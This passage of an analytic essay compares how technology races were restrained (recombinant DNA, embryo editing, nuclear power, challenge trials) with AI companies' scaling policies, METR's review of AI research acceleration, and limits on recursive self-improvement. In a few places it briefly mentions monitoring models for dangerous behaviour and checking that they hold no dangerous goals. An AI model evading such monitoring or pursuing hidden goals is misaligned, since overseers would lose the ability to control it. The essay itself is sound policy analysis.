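In exploratory analyses, players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though less consistently. In this game, only the player who took a risk was exposed to it. Scientists racing to build something dangerous would share the risk with everyone else, so they might be even more willing to take it.

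Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons AI labs race: they want to win, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In his model, three labs race through the 18-month scenario from his paper on risk ceilings, which carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit chosen for their joint benefit would stretch the scenario to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. The desire to win accounts for an average of 65 percent of the gap, though the share varies with the order in which Gan removes the two causes. He set the strength of that desire so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed, so the share is partly built into the model.

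Gan also finds that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that telling rivals how far ahead you are can make a race more dangerous, since publishing the results removes the lead. Full publication would also help foreign rivals, and would be a poor remedy for a race to make a virus.

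### Biotechnology after Asilomar

Genetic engineering started to become a business while biologists were still deciding whether it was safe. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique of recombinant DNA in November 1974 (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). That was four months after the letter asking for a moratorium and three months before the Asilomar conference. The patent's inventors, Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter. When Stanford biochemists objected, the university argued that a patent would help it control the technique and keep its use safe.

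Yi also describes what Janet Mertz lost by holding back. Mertz was the graduate student who was to carry out the monkey-virus experiment that Paul Berg put off, and she gave it up in 1971. Two years later a fellow student, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer got the patent. Mertz finished her doctorate and left for England to do other research.

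Genentech raced teams at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 the UCSF team used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had approved it, and later destroyed the results and started again. The Harvard team took its work on the human gene to a high-security laboratory in England. The NIH guidelines did not bind Genentech, a private company, and were more lenient toward genes built from chemicals, as Genentech's was. The rules slowed the universities more than Genentech, which announced success in 1978.

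Two changes in 1980 made such work much more profitable. In June the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that an inventor could patent a living, genetically altered bacterium. In December the Bayh-Dole Act let universities own inventions made with federal money and share the income with the inventors. American universities obtained a few hundred patents a year in the 1970s. In 1999 they filed 7,612 applications and earned $641 million from licences, according to their technology managers' association, whose figures appear in GMWatch's *corporate campus bullies in the lab*. Not every application becomes a patent, so the comparison exaggerates the growth, but the growth was still large.

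The NIH relaxed its safety rules over roughly the same years that commercial pressure grew, but that pressure may not have been the cause. *Scientific slop*, a paper on AI in genomics, says that most of the Asilomar restrictions disappeared within a decade "as competitive pressures mounted". Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, instead attribute the relaxation to growing knowledge. By then, scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

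The timing supports Berg and Singer. The NIH's first major relaxation took effect in January 1979, before the court ruling, the Bayh-Dole Act and Genentech's sale of shares. By then NIH scientists had also tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and had found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The rules would probably have loosened without commercial interest, though it probably made biologists and politicians more impatient. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, connects later relaxation to the Reagan administration's wish to help business. We can't tell from this case what companies would have done if the experiments had shown that the bacteria were dangerous.

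Around Boston, some companies even came to want regulation. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, just as the company was asking the city of Cambridge for permission to build a larger plant. Scheffler argues that firms learned to value local rules because the rules clarified what they could build and made public opposition less likely to stop them. Ninety communities in the area had such rules by 2024. But these rules covered how companies worked with recombinant DNA, and a company has much less reason to welcome a ban on making its product.

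Berg argued in a 2008 *Nature* essay that scientists in publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. His own experience at Asilomar supports this only in part. Companies already had representatives there, as Cobb (2025) points out in *Money and murder*, and Stanford had already applied for its patent. But few of the scientists at the meeting depended on selling anything. A similar meeting in 1985 would have included many people with shares to protect.

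### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of human eggs, sperm or early embryos, and those changes can pass to later generations. Biologists had a norm against it long before they could do it well. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists thought nobody should even consider it without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety.

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it urgent to decide whether to edit human embryos. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and there was broad public agreement. Some of the biologists calling for restraint had also attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns against treating Asilomar as a model.

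He Jiankui broke the norm in 2018 by editing a gene called CCR5 in the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his children, and the edits did not exactly match the natural mutation he wanted to copy. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, but none stopped him or warned the public. He had founded a gene-sequencing company, and the Chinese court that sent him to prison said he had sought fame and profit. Being first seems to have mattered to him at least as much as money, so the case also illustrates the priority rule.

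Almost everyone in the field condemned him. The norm then seems to have held for several years, partly because many countries also banned the practice. But in 2025 American start-ups entered the field openly. One of them, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million and would first study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Another, Manhattan Genomics, said it wanted to prevent inherited disease. Academic biologists could once discourage a colleague by refusing to fund, publish or hire him. A start-up with private investors doesn't need their funding, journals or jobs, and only has to find a few scientists who disagree with the norm.

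Other companies took the opposite side. In May 2025 an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, joined two scientific societies in asking for a ten-year international moratorium on germline editing. Many of the group's members develop treatments that edit a patient's own cells, and these edits aren't passed on to the patient's children. They have a lot to lose if a badly edited baby turns the public against all gene editing.

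### When customers pay for safety

Companies often have good reasons to be careful. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, and a court may make it pay the victims' families. Nielsen uses the term "market-supplied safety" for precautions that companies take out of commercial interest. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. When Nielsen asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make, he said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which passengers hate but would be very slightly safer. Government investigators and regulators deserve some of the credit for the fall in deaths, since they find out why planes crash and make every airline learn from it.

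Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm themselves, quickly and visibly. Markets supply it poorly when the harm takes decades to show, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with polluted rivers.

A company may skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents if that harm would come much later or fall mostly on other people. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and removes a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion disaster, so it prevents $50 million of harm on average. A company that would bear the whole loss immediately should pay for it. If the disaster would come 20 years later, and the company discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, the precaution is worth only $7.4 million to it today. If the disaster would come immediately but nine-tenths of the damage would fall on other people, the precaution is worth only $5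 million to the company.

AI companies face both kinds of harm. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from its users. The embarrassment helped persuade later companies to develop ways of making chatbots polite. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without consent, which mostly harm people who never bought the product. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

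Competition does not always reduce safety, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing companies that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition generally leads the companies building products to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit of making its model safer. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum standard raises safety, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The paper covers only fairly small, frequent accidents, not catastrophes, where the case for relying on customers to punish unsafe companies is weakest.

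Safety that customers want can also speed up a dangerous technology. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. The researchers who developed the method cared about safety, but it also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to become a huge commercial success, which helped set off the current race. Nielsen argues that controlling each system does little about the dangerous knowledge that such systems will make easier to get, and that companies have little reason to pay for defences against that knowledge. He does not conclude that developers should leave AI uncontrolled.

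### Using patents, taxes and liability

A patent lets its owner forbid others to use an invention, so the owner can set rules for how it is used. The Broad Institute, which holds important American patents on CRISPR, does not allow its licensees to use them for human germline editing. When it licensed the technology to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it also ruled out gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population.

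In 1978 the NIH decided that universities could license recombinant DNA inventions only to companies that followed its safety guidelines. But Stanford started selling licences to its recombinant DNA patent only in 1981, after the NIH had relaxed most of the rules, and Yi sees little evidence that patents controlled how people used the technique. Patents are also a limited means of control because they expire after about 20 years, have no force in countries where nobody has registered them, and depend on the owner continuing to refuse licences, however much those might earn.

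A tax can make a company take into account the harm it does to other people. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and a carbon tax is the usual example. In the invented example where nine-tenths of the damage would fall on strangers, a $45 million tax on companies that skip the precaution would make the $10 million precaution the cheaper choice. Nielsen has suggested an "AI danger tax" of this kind. It would be hard to set, because AI also brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it, and because the government would have to estimate the danger in advance, when nobody knows whether the chance of a given disaster is 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

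Liability doesn't require an estimate in advance, because a court can measure the damage after it happens. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the company in the example is worth $500 million, a 1 percent chance of losing everything costs it $5 million on average, so it would still skip the $10 million precaution. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring insurance. American nuclear operators must carry it and share the cost of a large accident, although the law also limits how much they can owe.

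No insurer could cover a disaster that destroyed most of the economy, and nobody could sue after one that killed everyone. The law professor Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay for taking the risk before a catastrophe made damages impossible to collect. This works only if smaller accidents happen first, and an engineered virus might cause a catastrophe without any.

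## Voluntary limits at AI companies

Some AI companies have promised to stop if their models become too dangerous, without waiting for an accident, a tax or a lawsuit. Most of these promises date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies have since made several of them depend on what their rivals do.

### From the pause letter to safety policies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter proposed that laboratories use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

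No major developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, Google released Gemini in December, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 had mostly depended on one funder and expected a conference within months. The AI companies had different investors and no reason to think the others would stop.

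Developers promised to pause later if certain conditions were met. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits each company would set for itself.

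### How a policy could halt development

A company describes a dangerous capability, such as being able to help somebody with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and then tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, or the company can't rule it out, the company has to delay release until certain safeguards are in place. For the most dangerous capabilities, it may also have to pause development until then.

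The delay therefore lasts until the safeguards are built, which gives people who want to release the model a reason to help with safety. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it as a past success of its policy.

Anthropic had to apply its rule in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make such weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month allowed it to release a model that had passed a threshold only with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. These included filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft. Anthropic had them ready, so the policy led to stricter safeguards without a visible halt.

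Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it.

The tests have become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the risk report Anthropic published that month and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. The staff survey that Anthropic relied on was too small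 to reveal much, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November, the research abilities of public models were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it might also lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

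Other companies added similar conditions in 2025. In February, Google DeepMind said it might adopt its own protocols only if other organisations adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) links the change to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

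Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026. Its policy had committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

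Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses its automated-research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will wait until its own precautions are as good. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but does not commit to it.

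| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | At the "Critical" level, a model is a superhuman researcher, or new generations arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 | AI speeds up progress substantially, or could fully automate a research team |
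| Main response | Security projects, monitoring and outside review | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety review before release |
| If rivals are less careful | No promise to delay unless clearly ahead | May relax its requirements | May not adopt its own protocols |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, which a board committee can overrule | Internal governance bodies |

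OpenAI's rule looks the strictest, and it was tested in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. By November it had released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so any halt was short. The disclosure was valuable, since OpenAI could have kept the result to itself. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that the 2025 framework committed OpenAI to little, because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

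Conditional promises can still be useful, but they don't guarantee a halt. Suppose two companies each promise to halt if there is strong evidence that the other has halted. Both keep their word whether both halt or neither does. To stop racing, one company has to halt first or both have to halt together, and each needs to be able to check on the other. The companies make checking difficult by keeping much of the evidence secret.

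### Anthropic crosses its threshold

The threshold for automated research is meant to warn of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic can meet it by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to AI and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling refers to progress, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that models are trained with

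$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

times as much effective computing power. Two such years multiply it by $9^2 = 81$, so the pace has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On 26 October the company filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it amended the filing to say that this had already occurred once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the filing again on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic now said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and its expectations for later models, not by "what we have observed from current models".

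Under the policy, Anthropic then had to carry out ambitious security research. It had to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for dangerous behaviour by employees or models. It also had to assess its models' behaviour systematically, and make its own testers better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays bounties to. It had to report on all this, with outside review, but did not have to stop or slow development.

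The recommendations for the industry are much harder to meet. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a top-tier state nor any insider, including its chief executive, could steal and misuse its models, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Without such an argument, Anthropic would have to delay only if it were clearly ahead of its rivals.

As of 12 November, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Anthropic had already started some of the required work, launching its security research projects by April. According to Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, Anthropic also told investors it had no plan to let Claude design its successors without substantial human oversight, and was considering a policy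 change to keep humans in control.

A gap in the policy also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met without identifying any model to which two of its duties apply. Its duties to delay and to get an outside review of a heavily redacted report apply to a "highly capable" model that has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic based its declaration on its overall pace and future models, without naming one. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

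### What METR found

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to test those models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, five days before Anthropic's declaration. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

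METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

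METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. This estimate is compatible with a doubling of progress, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

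METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of Anthropic's figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The review concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

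Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. That reading is plausible, but a range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether the company was above or below the threshold of two on a given day. The index also lags behind the research. If the pace of progress doubles and the company takes six months to notice, its models will by then have advanced as much as they used to in a year. Anthropic was therefore right to let expectations count, though forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and the evidence Anthropic redacted included some of its forecasts.

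### Who can hold a company to its word

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and the plans that depend on it. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose. The Trust can also demand an outside review. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

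OpenAI's history suggests that such structures are weak when a lot of money is at stake. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board had to leave.

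Employees can also restrain a company by protesting or resigning. In 2018 several thousand Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He went to Anthropic, so his departure may have moved his skills to another company more than it slowed the field. The employees who signed the 2026 statement on pacing did not threaten to resign or refuse work.

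Employees who insist on their right to criticise an AI company may risk losing money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after it became public, and he kept the shares. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Its staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the unredacted risk reports. Until July 2026 all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see these reports, but Anthropic narrowed access, saying that the company had grown and some of the information was too sensitive.

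Outside assessors can compare a company's public statements with its private data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions of their reports but not veto them. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

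In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers where the redactions mattered, but not what was missing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence. Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners report to a regulator that can fine or close the bank, while METR can only publish.

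Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, so missing a deadline doesn't in itself break the law. The government has other ways to stop a model, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

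Anthropic's share sale may have done as much for openness as its safety policy. The company made the November declaration in a document for investors, whom it can't legally mislead about important risks. That law protects people buying shares and only indirectly helps others who might be harmed.

### Should a careful company stay in the race?

Anthropic argues that a careful developer at the frontier can study the most powerful models, show that precautions are practical and influence regulation. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's, and OpenAI made agreements with embedded assessors a month after Anthropic announced its own. A company that stops alone may also achieve little. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, which began anyway when OpenAI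 released ChatGPT that November.

Critics reply that people worried about safety keep founding new competitors. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety there. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the company's October filing as a plan to speed up AI research with AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic's reason for the redactions also supports the critics, since it implies that the company has found methods that would speed up other developers.

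Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

$$1-0.96^5 \approx 18.5\%.$$

If one company stops, the risk falls to 15.1 percent. Each company can therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place. But a careful company reduces the total risk by staying only if its example and research lower each rival's risk by about a quarter, from 4 percent to 3. If its own risk is 2 percent, half that of the others, it needs to lower theirs by only about an eighth. If its presence makes the others hurry, staying increases the total risk.

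Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's limits influence its rivals. Rivals have copied Anthropic's documents and its arrangements for outside assessors, both of which take little time. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements because of rivals, an exception much like the one Anthropic had written six months earlier.

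## National rules and public opposition

A company that keeps a voluntary promise may lose customers to a rival that made none. A national law reduces that risk, at least within the country, because it applies to every company there.

Governments can slow a technology without banning it. Under a licensing system, developers have to show that a project is safe before they start, and the regulator can keep asking for more evidence. Under liability rules, they can go ahead but must pay for any damage. Conditions on funding are easy to impose, since the government only has to stop paying, but they bind only people who want its money. Ethics boards review studies on human subjects before they begin, and one board's refusal can stop a study. All of these measures add delay or expense, and a technology that becomes expensive enough will stop spreading even where it is legal.

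### Nuclear power

Stricter safety rules helped make nuclear power too expensive in the United States. In the early 1960s protesters stopped a plant planned for Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar local campaigns grew into a national movement. The movement never won a national ban, but federal regulators made the safety rules much stricter, sometimes while a plant was half built. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. No reactor begun after 1978 but before 2013 was ever finished. Heninger is unsure whether activists planned this outcome or regulators had no reason to care whether anyone built plants. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis,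 so the rules don't explain the whole decline.

Limits on using a technology also slow its improvement. For many products, the cost of each unit falls by a roughly constant fraction whenever the total number ever made doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, then after $n$ doublings a unit costs

$$0.8^n$$

times what it did at the start. Five doublings reduce the cost to 33 percent. If restrictions allow only one doubling in the same period, the cost is still 80 percent. Buyers then pay about 2.4 times as much as they would have, so they buy less, and the next doubling takes longer too.

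Reactors seem to have become cheaper to build as engineers gained experience until about 1970, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. After that, engineers built fewer plants and tried fewer small experimental designs, so they learned less about how to build cheaply and safely. But experience doesn't guarantee lower costs. Construction became more expensive after 1970 in most countries, with the exception of South Korea. Costs rose even in France, which now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.

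In some European countries, public opposition ended nuclear power. After the Chernobyl accident, between 70 and 80 percent of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Fukushima also set off large protests in Germany, and Angela Merkel's government decided to close the country's remaining reactors. The last ones shut down in April 2023.

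To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger assumes that, under better rules, nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, it would directly save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution and $30 billion of climate damage. Replacing natural gas instead would save hardly any money directly, but would prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage.

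The coal figures are too high for recent years. Coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so nuclear power would have had to replace all of it to reach them. They are more plausible for earlier decades, since coal's share was still 45 percent in 2010. The German estimate is firmer because it concerns reactors that actually closed. Shutting down half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution killed 1,100 more people a year. The reductions in nuclear waste and accident risk were worth $0.2 billion.

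Public opposition to nuclear power was misdirected. In the estimates Heninger uses, coal kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power kills 0.03. Deaths from coal smoke draw less attention because they happen one at a time, whereas a reactor accident is news all over the world. The link with nuclear weapons is a better reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why countries that could already build weapons gave up reactors. Holding back a technology can lead to more deaths if people keep using a more dangerous one.

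AI companies' demand for electricity has put the restrictions under pressure. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI, and that its supporters cite a race with China to justify discarding Cold War safety thresholds. Pressure from a few very rich customers may end rules that lasted forty years despite arguments about cheap electricity.

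### Human challenge trials and cautious regulators

In a human challenge trial, volunteers take a candidate vaccine and researchers then deliberately expose them to the disease. A challenge trial needs far fewer people than an ordinary trial and can finish in two months, because researchers don't have to wait for enough of thousands of participants to catch the disease by chance. During the Covid pandemic, about 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in one, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

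Heninger's study of these trials, also part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna started their large trials. Pfizer published its results about four months later, so a challenge trial would have saved two months. IFP had estimated that over 25 months the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and caused 1.1 to 1.4 million deaths. That averages $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths every two months. Heninger also compares American deaths before and after vaccines arrived, which gives a much lower estimate of about 20,000 deaths.

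But July was probably too early. By Heninger's own account, preparing a challenge trial usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, or eight at best, because researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that makes people only mildly ill. Scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020. Eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer had its trial results anyway. Manufacturers also needed time to make enough doses. Heninger considers skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to sick people, which might have saved six months, but calls this very speculative.

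The ethics boards that review such trials exist for good reasons. Between 1954 and 1971, researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook school in New York. In 1974, public anger over this and other abuses led Congress to pass the law on which today's boards are based. But like the regulators Evans and colleagues describe, a board gets more blame for its mistakes than credit for its successes. In the United States, researchers cannot appeal a board's refusal.

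Regulators of drugs and reactors are in a similar position. Suppose that a product would save 1,000 lives and cause 200 deaths. A regulator who gets full blame for every death, but only a tenth of the credit for every life saved, weighs credit for 100 lives against blame for 200 deaths and rejects the product. This regulator will approve a product only if it saves more than ten times as many people as it kills.

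Regulators' caution can be useful, because companies tend to take too many risks when they collect the profits and other people bear part of the harm. It matters most when the harm can't be undone. But how cautious regulators are depends on who complains, which may have little to do with the danger. In the late 1980s, American AIDS patients protested against delays at the Food and Drug Administration, and the agency began approving drugs faster. Regulators can also become too close to an industry. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

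It is also unclear how strongly anyone was tempted to build reactors or run challenge trials. Most of the health benefits of nuclear power would have gone to people breathing cleaner air, and no electricity company could have charged them for it. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by launching a vaccine two months earlier. AI Impacts, in its summary of the cases, is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. It does not settle whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. The uncertainty matters for AI because AI companies can charge their customers directly.

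### Gain-of-function research, 2011–2026

Much of the dispute over gain-of-function research goes back to two H5N1 bird flu papers that the US biosecurity board objected to in 2011. They came from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both teams used ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team altered the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air on its own. The NIH funded both teams, who wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature.

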